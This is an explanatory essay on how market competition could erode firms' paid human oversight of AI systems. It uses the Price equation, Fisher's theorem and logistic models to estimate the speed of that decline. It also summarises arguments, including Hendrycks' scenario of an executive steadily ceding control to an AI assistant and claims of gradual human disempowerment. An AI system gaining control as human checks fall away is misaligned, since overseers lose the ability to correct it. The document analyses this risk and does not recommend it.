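# How fast market selection erodes costly human oversight: the Price equation and variance in fitness among firms

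## What does it mean for competition to select against human oversight?

Many firms now give AI systems work that employees used to do, and some also pay people to oversee those systems. Human oversight means that people inside a firm review or approve what an AI system does, or can stop it. Firms must pay wages for it, and it takes time. Several writers on the risks of AI argue that this puts firms with oversight at a disadvantage, and that competition will make them rare, much as natural selection makes a trait rare among animals when it reduces survival or reproduction. Economists have applied selection to firms since at least Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Selection requires only that firms differ in a way that affects how fast they grow, and that the difference lasts for a while, so it does not depend on genes.

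### How a cost becomes slower growth

Suppose two firms process claims for insurance companies. Both run the same AI model and charge $11 a claim, and each has half the market. One firm spends $10.00 to handle a claim. The other spends $10.20 because it employs people who check a sample of the model's decisions and can halt the model.

If the overseen firm raises its price to cover the 20 cents, some insurers will switch. If it holds its price, it earns 80 cents a claim while its rival earns a dollar. Checking also takes time, so a decision that the rival returns in a minute may wait for a reviewer, and some customers will go elsewhere just because of the delay. The overseen firm still makes a profit and is so far in no danger of failing. Selection depends on what the two firms do with their profits.

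Bloch, in *Evolutionary Price Theory* (2025), draws on earlier models by Richard Nelson, Sidney Winter and Stanley Metcalfe to describe what happens next. At the going price the cheaper firm earns extra profit and spends some of it on new capacity. Its additional output pushes the price down. Once the price drops below the full cost of the other firms, they stop expanding, although they keep operating as long as the price covers their running costs. The cheaper firm's market share rises throughout. The growth rule in these models is short enough to write out:

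growth rate = (price ÷ cost − 1) × (fraction of profit reinvested) ÷ (capital needed per dollar of yearly cost)

Suppose both claims firms reinvest half their profit and need one dollar of capital for each dollar of yearly cost. The firm without reviewers then grows by 5.0 percent in the first year and the overseen firm by 3.9 percent, so a cost difference of 2 percent produces a growth difference of about one percentage point. The size of this gap depends on how much capital the business needs and how much profit the firms reinvest. If the business needed half as much capital, the same 20-cent cost difference would produce a gap of about two points. If both firms paid out all their profit to their owners, there would be no gap.

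Outside investment can widen the gap between firms. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe how losses drive a firm out of a market when it exhausts its retained earnings or when investors decline to give it more capital. Weak profits could slow a firm's growth through the same channels well before it makes a loss.

Higher costs also do not always slow a firm's growth. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014), in *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, point out that profitable firms differ in how much they want to expand, and that a growing firm may have to offer higher wages to recruit, which reduces its cost advantage. Firms also differ in the quality of what they sell, and a claims processor whose reviewers catch expensive mistakes may win customers as a result. In theoretical work that Blume and Easley summarise, prices change as firms grow,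 the ranking of firms by profitability can change with them, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. Showing that oversight slows a firm down therefore requires measuring its growth as well as what it spends on reviewers.

### The basic vocabulary

The trait is the property of each firm that we average across the market. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a firm with human oversight and 0 for a firm without. It could also be an amount, such as the fraction of decisions that a person checks.

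Fitness is the factor by which a firm's size grows over a period. *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis* (Andersen, 2004) defines it equivalently as one plus the growth rate. The two claims firms have fitness 1.050 and 1.039, and a firm that closes has fitness 0. A firm can owe its fitness to luck, so high fitness doesn't imply merit. A firm with fitness above 1 can still lose market share. The overseen claims firm sells more than it did a year ago but has lost market share, because average fitness in its market is about 1.045.

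The overseen share, p, is the fraction of the market held by firms with human oversight. In the claims market, it falls from 0.500 to 0.497 in a year. Because p is based on sales, not the number of companies, one very large firm with reviewers can outweigh fifty small ones without them.

The growth gap, written s, is the yearly difference in expected log growth between firms without oversight and firms with it. For the claims firms it is about 0.010. Logarithms are convenient because growth compounds, whereas gaps in log growth add up from year to year. "Expected" means averaged over luck. In a single year, winning or losing one big client could easily move a firm's sales by twenty times the growth gap.

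The variance of a trait measures how much firms differ in it. It is the average of each firm's squared distance from the market average, with larger firms given more weight. In the claims market, the average trait is 0.5 and each firm lies 0.5 away from it, so the variance is 0.25. If both firms employed reviewers, the variance would be zero, and competition between them could not select against oversight, however much the reviewers cost.

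Covariance measures whether two properties vary together. To calculate it, we multiply each firm's difference from the average trait by its difference from average fitness, then average the products using the same weights. The overseen firm is 0.5 above average on the trait and about 0.0054 below average on fitness, and its rival differs by the same amounts in the opposite directions, so the covariance is about −0.0027. A negative covariance means that competition is selecting against oversight in the statistical sense.

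Competition can select against oversight in the statistical sense even if oversight does not slow firms' growth. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), which applies the same mathematics to firms and AI governance, stresses that a covariance involves no assumption about causes. If most overseen firms were old banks, and old banks grew slowly for other reasons, the covariance between oversight and growth would be negative even if reviewers cost nothing. Showing that the cost of oversight holds firms back requires further evidence, such as a comparison between otherwise similar firms that differ in oversight.

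### Three ways oversight becomes rarer

If the market share of firms with human oversight falls from 60 to 50 percent, the drop alone doesn't show why. These firms may have shrunk or closed as rivals took their customers. Firms with a tenth of the market may have dismissed their reviewers without any customers moving. Or new firms without reviewers may have captured a sixth of the market, while the mix among older firms stayed the same.

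Alchian showed how the average practice in an industry can change even if no firm changes its own. He imagined wages rising and every businessman telling an interviewer that he does not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that happen to use less labour for each unit of capital have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm eventually uses less labour. Similarly, the overseen share could keep falling even if every manager in a market sincerely promised to keep human oversight and kept the promise.

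Firms can also drop oversight themselves. Alchian expected imitation to be common, because managers who cannot work out the best course tend to copy whatever successful firms appear to have in common. A firm that sees a fast-growing rival without reviewers might dismiss its own, even if the saving had nothing to do with the rival's growth. The overseen share then falls as soon as the reviewers leave, without the firm having to lose sales first.

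A founder who builds a company around AI agents from the start has no reviewers to dismiss, so oversight may decline without anyone giving it up. If enough of these companies enter and grow, the overseen share falls even if no established firm changes its behavior.

Economists who study productivity separate the same kinds of change. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) splits the change in an industry's average productivity into four parts: change within surviving firms, shifts in market share among them, the entry of new firms and the exit of old ones. The same arithmetic applies to oversight, with exit treated as a firm's market share shrinking to zero. Entry contributes the new firms' market share multiplied by the difference between their average and the survivors' average. If new firms with no reviewers hold a sixth of the market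 and the survivors average 0.60, entry contributes 1/6 × (0 − 0.60) = −0.10, which accounts for the whole ten-point fall.

Estimates of how much competition contributed to a change can depend on the accounting method. Melitz and Polanec studied Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, when productivity rose by 40 to 50 percent, and found that older methods misstated the role of entry and exit by as much as 10 percentage points of that growth. Similar errors are likely when estimating how much of a decline in oversight came from competition between firms and how much from managers changing their minds.

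### The argument and the missing model

The best-known version of the evolutionary argument comes from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a chief executive who starts by letting an AI assistant draft emails and suggest purchases. After months without an error, the executive checks its work less. The assistant gets control of the inbox, then access to bank accounts, then open-ended goals. The executive also sees businesses with tighter limits on AI falling behind, which is a reason to loosen the limits further. Hendrycks writes that companies that resist "don't stand a chance".

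This story combines two of the three routes. The executive drops oversight voluntarily, partly because of what is happening to other firms, and the firms that refuse lose out to competitors. Hendrycks does not say how much of the change each route would account for, so a reader who accepts one but doubts the other cannot tell how much that doubt should matter.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue more broadly that economies, cultures and states stay roughly in line with what people want partly because they currently depend on people taking part in them. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that dependence weakens, and so do explicit means of control such as voting and consumer choice. On this account, people could lose their influence through a long series of modest improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover.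 The loss of human oversight inside firms would be one part of that process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

The economist Tyler Cowen had a different complaint, which was that a longer paper by Hendrycks lacked a model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that he would find "an actual model" very useful. Evolutionary biology and economics both have many models, and Cowen could not see why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without one. He wanted any model to include two simple facts about human choice. People will keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least at first. They can also set terms for an AI system, much as an employer does for an employee, and stop investing in systems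 that do too little of what they want.

Cowen was writing about selection among AI systems, which is a somewhat different problem from selection among the firms that use them, but his request applies to both. If customers prefer a service that people check, the growth gap will be smaller than the cost of checking suggests, and it might even change sign. A model requires a value for this effect, which a verbal argument could leave out.

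Since then, economists and policy researchers have built formal models of related problems. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows how competition can push firms to automate more than is good for them collectively, but its firms are identical and exist for a single period, so they have no differences for selection to act on. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is unstable because checking AI output becomes the bottleneck and the supply of capable overseers is slow to respond. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, examine which groups can settle a decision and how many humans those groups still include.

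*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to describing competition between firms. In one case, firms gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. In another, the economy has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, and an improvement in AI can wipe out the human-only firms all at once. The paper measures progress by AI capability, so "all at once" means at a capability threshold, not within a particular number of years.

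Human oversight is "selected against" when its covariance with firms' fitness is negative, which gives the direction of change but not its speed. The phrase applies to the claims market, where the overseen share fell from 50 to 49.7 percent in a year, and would apply equally to a market where it fell from 50 to 10 percent in the same time. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could evolve faster than fruit flies, but a claims processor still has to win its customers one contract at a time. Showing that competition works against human oversight therefore does not establish whether overseen firms would become rare in three years or in three hundred.

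## What do the Price equation and Fisher's theorem say about firms?

The Price equation describes how the average of a trait changes between two dates. We can use it to calculate how much of a fall in the overseen share comes from firms growing at different rates and how much comes from firms changing their own practice.

George Price, an American chemist who turned to evolutionary genetics, published the equation in 1970. His last work at IBM had involved simulating the market mechanisms of private enterprise (Frank 1995, *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*). He later listed the rise and fall of firms among the processes that a general theory of selection should cover. Nothing in the equation is specific to genes, so we can use market shares in place of gene frequencies.

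### Deriving the equation

Give each firm in a market a number i. At the start of the year, firm i has market share qᵢ and trait zᵢ. Its size grows over the year by the factor wᵢ, which is its fitness. The average trait is z̄ = Σqᵢzᵢ and average fitness is w̄ = Σqᵢwᵢ, where Σ means adding up over all firms. At the end of the year the firm's market share is

qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ ÷ w̄

so a firm that grows exactly as fast as the average keeps its share. If the firm's trait has changed by Δzᵢ in the meantime, the change in the market average is

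Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σqᵢzᵢ

Now substitute the formula for qᵢ′ and collect the terms that contain Δzᵢ:

Δz̄ = (Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄) ÷ w̄ + (Σqᵢwᵢ Δzᵢ) ÷ w̄

The expression Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄ is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is another way to write the covariance. Using E for an average weighted by market share, we get the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(wΔz) ÷ w̄

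The covariance term is the selection effect. The term with Δz is the transmission effect, a name from biology, where a trait can change as parents pass it on to offspring. For firms, it covers any change a firm makes in its own practice. Fitness appears in this term because the equation weights each firm's change by the firm's size at the end of the year.

The numbering always refers to the firms that existed at the start. In *The signs of change in economic evolution*, Andersen and Holm (2014) explain how to handle firms that split or merge. A spin-off counts as part of its parent, and a merged firm can be divided between its two predecessors in proportion to their original sizes. A new firm has no predecessor, so it needs a separate entry term, as in the productivity accounts of Melitz and Polanec.

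### A market with four firms

Suppose a market has four firms of equal size, and none of them changes its practice during the year.

| Firm | Human oversight | Growth factor | Share at start | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 25% | 20.93% |
| B | yes | 1.24 | 25% | 28.84% |
| C | no | 0.95 | 25% | 22.09% |
| D | no | 1.21 | 25% | 28.14% |

The average growth factor is 1.07 for the overseen firms and 1.08 for the others, so w̄ is 1.075. The covariance between oversight and fitness is −0.0025, and dividing it by w̄ gives a selection effect of −0.0023. The transmission effect is zero, so the overseen share falls from 50 to 49.77 percent.

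Individual firms' market shares changed much more than that. Firm A lost about four points and firm B gained almost four, but both have oversight, so the changes nearly cancel.

The variance of the four growth factors is 0.0229. If every firm had grown by the average factor for its type, 1.07 or 1.08, the variance would have been 0.000025. Oversight therefore accounts for about a thousandth of the variance in growth. The rest comes from differences between A and B, which both have oversight, and between C and D, which both lack it.

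A large variance in growth allows fast selection against oversight but doesn't guarantee it. With a variance of 0.0229, the overseen share could have fallen by as much as 7.0 points in one year. For that to happen, both overseen firms would have needed growth factors of about 0.92 and both of their rivals about 1.23, giving a correlation of −1 between oversight and growth. In the table, the correlation is −0.03 and the share falls by 0.23 points.

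Now suppose firm B stops reviewing a tenth of its business during the year, so its trait drops from 1 to 0.9. Firm B holds 28.84 percent of the market at the end of the year, which makes the transmission effect −0.0288, about twelve times the selection effect.

We can also write the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance. The slope is that of the straight line that best predicts a firm's fitness from its trait. For a trait that firms either have or lack, it is simply the difference between the average growth factors of the two types, w₁ for overseen firms and w₀ for the others. The variance of the trait is p(1 − p). If no firm changes its practice, the yearly change in the overseen share is then

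Δp = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) ÷ w̄

For the four firms this is 0.25 × (−0.01) ÷ 1.075, which again gives −0.0023. The slope gives the exact selection effect however poorly the line fits, and here the line predicts the growth of the individual firms very badly. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out that some authors have mistakenly thought the equation assumes a linear relationship between trait and fitness.

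The table can't show whether reviewers slowed firms A and B down or the two firms were unlucky. If firm B had won one more contract and grown by a factor of 1.27, the overseen share would have risen to 50.1 percent. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, notes that pure chance can inflate the covariance. Gardner's remedy is to replace each firm's actual growth factor with its expected value, averaged over all the ways the year could have gone. The covariance of the trait with expected fitness then measures selection, and any remaining difference in growth is due to chance. We can't observe expected growth factors directly, so we would have to estimate them from many firms or many years.

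### Fisher's theorem

Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. In his wording, fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. He compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics.

We can get a simple version from the Price equation by making fitness itself the trait. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance. If every firm also keeps the same growth factor from year to year, the transmission effect is zero and

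Δw̄ = Var(w) ÷ w̄

For the four firms, this is 0.0229 ÷ 1.075, or 0.0213. Average fitness rises from 1.075 to 1.096 because firms B and D, which grow fastest, now hold more of the market.

The simple version of Fisher's theorem assumes that all differences in growth between firms persist. If firm A shrank because it lost one large client, and firm B grew because it won that client, there is no reason to expect the same growth factors next year. Very uneven growth therefore doesn't mean that a market must quickly get rid of anything costly, including reviewers.

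Biologists had a different problem with the theorem. In many of their models, average fitness did not rise as Fisher seemed to claim, and most authors concluded that the theorem held only under special conditions. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that they had misunderstood Fisher, who was describing only the part of the change in average fitness that natural selection causes.

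In Price's notation, average fitness is M = ΣbQ. Here Q is the frequency of a gene variant in the population and b is its average effect on fitness, and the sum runs over all variants. Both can change over time, so with primes for the later values, the total change is

ΔM = (ΣbQ′ − ΣbQ) + (Σb′Q′ − ΣbQ′)

Fisher credited natural selection with the part in which the frequencies change while the effects stay fixed. He attributed the other part, in which the effects change, to the environment, which for him included climate, crowding, other species and even the ways genes modify one another's effects.

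In Fisher's theorem, the part of the change in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. This is the portion of the variance we can predict by adding up the average effects of each individual's genes, so it excludes differences due to luck. For firms, the counterpart is the heritable variance in fitness, the portion tied to traits that firms keep from one period to the next.

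If oversight is the only lasting difference among the four firms, the heritable variance is 0.000025, and selection raises average fitness by 0.000025 ÷ 1.075, or about 0.00002. Multiplying the effect of oversight on growth, −0.01, by the change in its frequency, −0.0023, gives the same number. The simple version of the theorem, which uses the total variance, gave an increase about nine hundred times as large.

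Fisher expected changes in the environment to cancel most of what selection achieves. No population can keep growing quickly forever, so average growth has to stay near zero in the long run. Similarly, if total sales in an industry are constant, the average growth factor is 1 every year, no matter how strongly selection favours the cheaper firms. In Fisher's terms, the fall in price as the cheaper claims firm expands is a deterioration of the environment.

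A trait's effect can also change, for instance if insurers start requiring human review. Price wrote that selection improves a species only for conditions "that existed an instant earlier". According to Frank, Price found Fisher's theorem mathematically interesting but of little practical value.

Baez's *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* restates Fisher's theorem in a form that remains true when fitnesses change. Baez uses a quantity from information theory, which he calls the rate of learning, to measure how fast the distribution of types is changing. The square of this rate equals the variance in fitness. A large variance therefore means that market shares are changing quickly, but average fitness need not be rising. In one lizard species Baez describes, orange males beat blue, blue beat yellow and yellow beat orange, so the three types can keep replacing one another without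 any lasting improvement. In the four-firm market, the shares of individual firms change quickly while the split between overseen and other firms hardly moves.

### Fisher's principle in economics

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter reported a version of Fisher's result for costs in a footnote to their 1982 book, which Andersen discusses. In their model, if competition only shifts market share between firms, average unit cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of unit cost across firms. *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (Metcalfe, 1994) builds a model of competing firms around this kind of relationship. It also examines increasing returns, where a firm's efficiency depends on its scale or growth.

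The result follows from the Price equation when unit cost is the trait. Suppose each extra dollar of unit cost, c, lowers a firm's growth factor by k. The covariance between cost and fitness is then −k × Var(c), and

Δc̄ = −k × Var(c) ÷ w̄

In the claims market, the two firms have unit costs of $10.00 and $10.20, so the variance in unit cost is 0.01. Their growth factors give a k of about 0.054. Average cost therefore falls by k times the variance, or about a twentieth of a cent, in the first year.

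Real firms also differ in cost for many other reasons, such as rent, wages and the quality of their software. Suppose these raise the variance from 0.01 to 0.26. Average cost then falls 26 times as fast, by about 1.3 cents a year. But if the other differences are unrelated to oversight, selection against reviewers stays slow. Overseen firms still grow about one percentage point more slowly on average, and their market share falls no faster than before.

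Metcalfe's principle covers only selection. Andersen used the full Price equation to include changes inside firms as well. He applied it to productivity, weighting each firm by its share of the industry's capital, and called the transmission effect the "innovation effect", though it also includes imitation and learning. He lists random drift among its causes too, which is a little misleading because luck in growth enters through the covariance, as it does for firm B. He recommends the equation mainly for short periods, because the conditions that favour one kind of firm over another rarely last long.

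Andersen and Holm describe variance as the fuel of selection. In the claims market, average cost would approach $10.00 as the overseen firm's share approached zero, and would then stop falling unless someone found a cheaper method. Selection can increase the variance on which it acts before reducing it, although Andersen writes that it reduces it. If overseen firms hold 95 percent of a market, the variance of oversight is 0.0475, and it rises to 0.25 as their share falls to half before shrinking.

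Selection can also act on oversight without changing its average. Suppose three equal firms check none, half and all of their AI systems' decisions. The firm that checks half grows by 6 percent, and the other two don't grow. The average amount of checking stays at half, and the covariance between checking and fitness is zero. But the other two firms lose market share, and the variance of checking falls from 0.167 to 0.163. Andersen and Holm call this stabilizing selection, and they measure it by applying the Price equation to the variance of a trait instead of its mean. If some checking pays for itself but complete checking does not, competition could favour a moderate amount of oversight.

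### Selection inside firms

The transmission effect can itself include selection. If a firm has reviewers in only one of its two divisions and moves money and work to the other, its overall level of oversight falls even though neither division has changed its practice. Frank shows that we can apply the Price equation again within each group. Inside a firm, this separates selection among divisions from changes within each division.

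*From Firms to Computation* extends this idea to organisations that contain both people and AI agents, but tracks performance instead of oversight. Its equation has one term for selection between groups, such as teams or firms, and separate terms for selection among the people and among the AI systems within each group. Fitness might mean promotions or a larger budget for a person, and how often the organisation uses it and how much computing power it gets for an AI system. Other terms relate the fitness of people to the performance of the AI systems they work with, and the fitness of AI systems to the performance of people.

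This version includes selection within firms, which can't be seen in market shares. If an organisation prefers AI tools that need less review and copies them from team to team, oversight could decline without any firm losing customers. According to the paper, organisations can copy a successful AI system immediately, while people take days or weeks to adapt and institutional rules take months or years.

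*From Firms to Computation* also models competition between sets of rules. A set of rules spreads when the performance it produces, minus the cost of running it, is above average. Human oversight is one of the costs, so it can spread in this model if it improves the work of people and AI systems by more than it costs.

The terms that pair people with AI systems are harder to justify as part of a Price equation. The usual derivation multiplies each member's fitness by that same member's trait, so it never produces a term that combines one agent's fitness with another's performance. If we add such terms, the total need not equal the actual change. They may still be useful for measuring how well people and AI systems work together. The paper gives no values for them, lists their measurement as an open question, and does not estimate how fast oversight would decline.

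### From an identity to a forecast

The Price equation follows from definitions and algebra alone, so it is true of every market in every year. Some critics think this makes it empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that a team wins by scoring one goal more than its opponent. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield similarly warned that people who use the equation can wrongly believe they have built a model. Frank (2012) discusses both criticisms in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*.

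Frank agrees that the equation is a tautology, and called it one himself in 1995. He compares it to the analysis of variance, a standard statistical method that also just divides a total into parts. Gardner answers the football joke by saying that a child learning the game needs to know that the aim is to score more goals than the other team, and that the Price equation similarly provides a general definition of selection.

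These replies defend the equation as a way to account for change. Two people who disagree about why oversight declined in an industry can use it to agree on what to measure. But the critics are right that it cannot forecast change by itself, and Frank and Gardner both accept this.

Van Veelen and colleagues also objected that the covariance lacks a proper basis in probability theory. Andersen and Holm reply that it describes a complete population at two dates, so it doesn't have to be an estimate from a sample. That is a good answer for a full count of past market shares, but conclusions about other firms or future years still need a statistical model.

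Karev's *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* explains why the Price equation can't predict more than one step ahead. To calculate next year's selection effect, we need next year's covariance between fitness (w) and the trait (z), which depends on this year's average of w²z. The covariance in the year after depends on the average of w³z, and so on without end. Karev shows that we can predict further ahead if we know the starting distribution and have a rule for fitness. For example, if each firm keeps the same growth factor wᵢ, its market share after t years is proportional to qᵢwᵢᵗ, where qᵢ is its starting share.

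The forecast for the four-firm market depends heavily on what we assume. If every firm keeps its growth factor, the overseen share falls to 49.77 percent in the first year, rises to 49.80 percent in the second and reaches 55.0 percent after ten years. The share recovers because firm B, the fastest-growing firm, has oversight.

In a hypothetical market with many firms, luck changes every year and averages out within each type, so overseen firms together grow by a factor of 1.07 each year and the others by 1.08. The first year is the same as in the previous example, but the overseen share then keeps falling, to 47.7 percent after ten years. Both forecasts satisfy the Price equation in every year and fit the first year's data equally well.

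The forecast of a falling share needs very little information because there are only two types of firm. *A stochastic version of the Price equation reveals the interplay of deterministic and stochastic processes in evolution* points out that the average then determines the whole distribution. If 49.77 percent of the market has oversight, 50.23 percent does not, and we can use the formula for Δp again the next year. This works as long as the two average growth factors stay constant, luck averages out, firms keep their practices and no new firms enter. The ratio of market share with oversight to market share without it is then multiplied by w₁ ÷ w₀ each year, which in this example reduces it by 0.9 percent a year.

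If some of these conditions fail, a forecast needs additional rules, such as one for how often firms dismiss their reviewers or one for how the cost of oversight changes as AI improves. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) cites a proof by Karen Page and Martin Nowak that, in continuous time, the Price equation is equivalent to the replicator-mutator equation, a standard model in which types grow at different rates and can turn into one another. For firms, the types would be those with oversight and those without it, and a forecaster would have to measure or assume how often firms drop or adopt it.

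## How long does a small cost take to remove oversight?

The growth gap, s, determines the overseen share in every later year if the market has enough firms for luck to average out, firms keep their practices, and no new firms enter.

Let A be the total sales of the firms with human oversight and B the total sales of the firms without it. If B grows at the rate r, A grows at the rate r − s. The ratio A ÷ B equals p ÷ (1 − p), the odds that a dollar of sales goes to an overseen firm. When we take logarithms and subtract one growth rate from the other, r cancels, so the growth of the market as a whole has no effect on the odds:

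d/dt ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = −s

The quantity ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] is the log-odds of oversight, or logit(p). It is 2.2 when overseen firms hold 90 percent of the market, zero at 50 percent and −2.2 at 10 percent, and it falls by s each year. Its rate of change also equals (dp/dt) ÷ [p(1 − p)], which gives

dp/dt = −s·p(1 − p)

Because the log-odds fall along a straight line, we can find the time between any two market shares, p₀ and p₁, by dividing the total fall by the yearly fall:

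years = [logit(p₀) − logit(p₁)] ÷ s

The overseen share itself follows an S-shaped path called a logistic curve. The table lists how many years each of three parts of the decline takes.

| Growth gap (s) | From 99% to 90% | From 90% to 10% | From 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 2,400 | 4,400 | 2,400 |
| 1% a year | 240 | 440 | 240 |
| 5% a year | 48 | 88 | 48 |
| 30% a year | 8 | 15 | 8 |

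With the claims market's growth gap of about 1 percent, competition would take more than four centuries to reduce the overseen share from 90 to 10 percent. With a gap of 30 percent, the overseen firms would lose 26 percent of their sales every year if the firms without oversight had constant sales. For the overseen share to fall from 90 to 10 percent within a decade, s would have to be 0.44, which under the same assumption means the overseen firms would lose 36 percent of their sales every year.

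The choice of starting and finishing points matters less than the growth gap. With a gap of 1 percent, a fall from 95 to 5 percent takes 590 years instead of 440. If the true gap is 2 percent, the original 440 years become 220. An estimate of s that is wrong by a factor of ten therefore makes the forecast time wrong by a factor of ten.

### Measuring the gap

Biologists use the same formula for competing strains of microbes. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* (Gill, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a web notebook that tracks coronavirus variants in Canada. By the notebook's method, a variant with an advantage of 0.1 per day takes 44 days to rise from a 10 percent share to 90 percent. A type of firm with an advantage of 0.1 per year would take 44 years.

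As these examples show, s is a rate, so it has no meaning without a unit of time. Chevin (2010) found in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* that many biologists had lost this unit by reporting the ratio of two growth rates instead of the difference. In six of the nine articles he reviewed, readers could not work out how fast selection was acting.

It is easy to make the same mistake with firms and compare growth rates by their ratio instead of their difference. Suppose that overseen firms grow at 1 percent a year and their rivals at 2 percent, while in another market the rates are 20 and 21 percent. The overseen firms grow half as fast as their rivals in the first market and almost as fast in the second. But if these are log growth rates, the overseen share falls equally fast in both markets, because the gap is one percentage point in each.

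The formula also requires s to stay constant. Chevin gives the example of two strains that grow at different speeds when there is plenty of room but have the same maximum population size. As they approach that maximum, both stop growing and s falls to zero, so the slower strain survives.

Something similar would happen in the claims market if equipment never wore out. Once the price fell to $10.00, neither firm would expand, and the overseen firm could keep its remaining customers indefinitely if the price still covered its running costs. But equipment does wear out, and a firm that can't recover its full costs will struggle to replace it. The overseen firm's share would keep falling, at a speed that depends partly on how long the equipment lasts.

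### Why the decline starts and ends slowly

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the market has oversight. With a growth gap of 1 percent, the share with oversight falls by 0.25 percentage points a year at that point. It falls by 0.09 points a year when it is 90 percent, and by 0.01 points when it is 99 percent.

When 99 percent of the market has oversight, an overseen firm competes almost entirely with other firms that pay for reviewers. The few firms without reviewers grow faster, but growing 1 percent faster from 1 percent of the market gains them about a hundredth of a percentage point of market share. When only 1 percent of the market has oversight, overseen firms have many cheaper rivals but little market share left to lose.

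Overseen firms lose a fraction s(1 − p) of their market share each year, so the pressure on each one increases as oversight becomes rarer. With a gap of 1 percent, the annual loss is 0.01 percent when almost every firm has reviewers and approaches 1 percent when almost none do. At that point, their market share halves about every 69 years, even though the market average hardly changes.

A stable overseen share is therefore weak evidence that oversight slows growth only slightly. Suppose the growth gap is 30 percent and the share starts at 99 percent. The share is still 83 percent after ten years, but it is 20 percent after twenty. A straight line through the first decade would have predicted 67 percent. Plotting the log-odds is a better way to estimate s from market shares, because they fall by the same amount in both decades.

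The table assumes that each firm either has oversight or lacks it, but firms could check different fractions of their AI systems' decisions. If each increase in the fraction checked slows growth in proportion, we can replace p(1 − p) with the variance of that fraction. For a given average, this variance is largest when some firms check everything and the rest check nothing, so the times in the table are the shortest possible for a given s.

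Suppose half the market checks 40 percent of decisions and the other half checks 60 percent. The average is 50 percent, but the variance is 0.01 instead of 0.25, so selection reduces the average 25 times more slowly. It also can't push the average below 40 percent unless some firm starts checking less.

### Which variance sets the speed?

Firms' growth rates vary for many reasons, and oversight may account for only a small part of that variation. If oversight were the only cause, the variance in log growth would be s²p(1 − p). With a growth gap (s) of 1 percent and half the market overseen (p = 0.5), this is 0.000025.

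Firms also grow at different rates for idiosyncratic reasons, such as winning a large contract or losing an important employee. If this noise has a yearly standard deviation, σ, of 0.30, the variance in log growth rises to about 0.09, some 3,600 times what it was without the noise, but the overseen share is still expected to fall by 0.25 percentage points a year.

The noise raises the average growth factor of each type, because a firm whose log growth is 0.30 above average gains more sales than a firm 0.30 below average loses. If the noise is normally distributed, the increase is about 4.6 percent when σ is 0.30 and about 20 percent when σ is 0.60. The increase is the same for both types, so it cancels when we calculate the odds.

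The increases would not cancel if oversight made growth steadier. Suppose σ is 0.25 for overseen firms and 0.30 for the others. In a market with very many firms, more firms of the more variable type grow very large, and these raise that type's total sales. The gap between the two types' total growth rises from 1 percent to about 2.4 percent, and the overseen firms' share falls from 90 to 10 percent in about 185 years instead of 440. Reviewers who prevent large losses without preventing large gains could have the opposite effect, since they would raise average growth as well as making it steadier.

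In line with Fisher's theorem, selection raises average log growth at the rate −s × dp/dt = s²p(1 − p), which equals the variance in log growth due to oversight. Fisher allowed for exceptions to his theorem, including "the effect of random sampling", as quoted by Karev.

The variance gives the rate at which average growth rises. For a given overseen share, the share falls at a speed proportional to the standard deviation that oversight causes. If s doubles, the variance due to oversight quadruples, but the share falls only twice as fast.

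Other lasting differences, such as management quality, add to the heritable variance without changing this speed, just as differences in rent did in the claims market. They would matter only if well-managed firms, for example, were more or less likely than others to employ reviewers.

Selection is therefore faster when there is more heritable variance in fitness, provided that the variance is tied to the trait in question. The same claim about total variance is misleading, because two markets with the same growth gap can lose oversight equally fast even if growth is far more uneven in one of them.

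### Total variance as an upper limit

Total variance does limit how fast selection can be, as it did in the four-firm market. The limit exists because a covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations (SD):

|Cov(w, z)| ≤ SD(w) × SD(z)

Suppose the standard deviation of firms' growth factors is 30 percent of their average, and half the market has oversight. The standard deviation of the oversight trait is then 0.5, so selection can change the overseen share by at most 15 percentage points in a year, and only if growth depends on oversight alone. With a 1 percent growth gap between firms with and without oversight, the expected change is 0.25 points, a sixtieth of the maximum.

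The geneticist James Crow used this idea to measure how much selection there could be in human populations. In *Some Possibilities for Measuring Selection Intensities in Man* (1958), he proposed dividing the variance in people's number of children by the square of the average number. He called this ratio the Index of Total Selection, but biologists now usually call it the opportunity for selection. For firms, it is the variance of growth factors divided by the square of the average growth factor. In the example, this ratio is 0.09.

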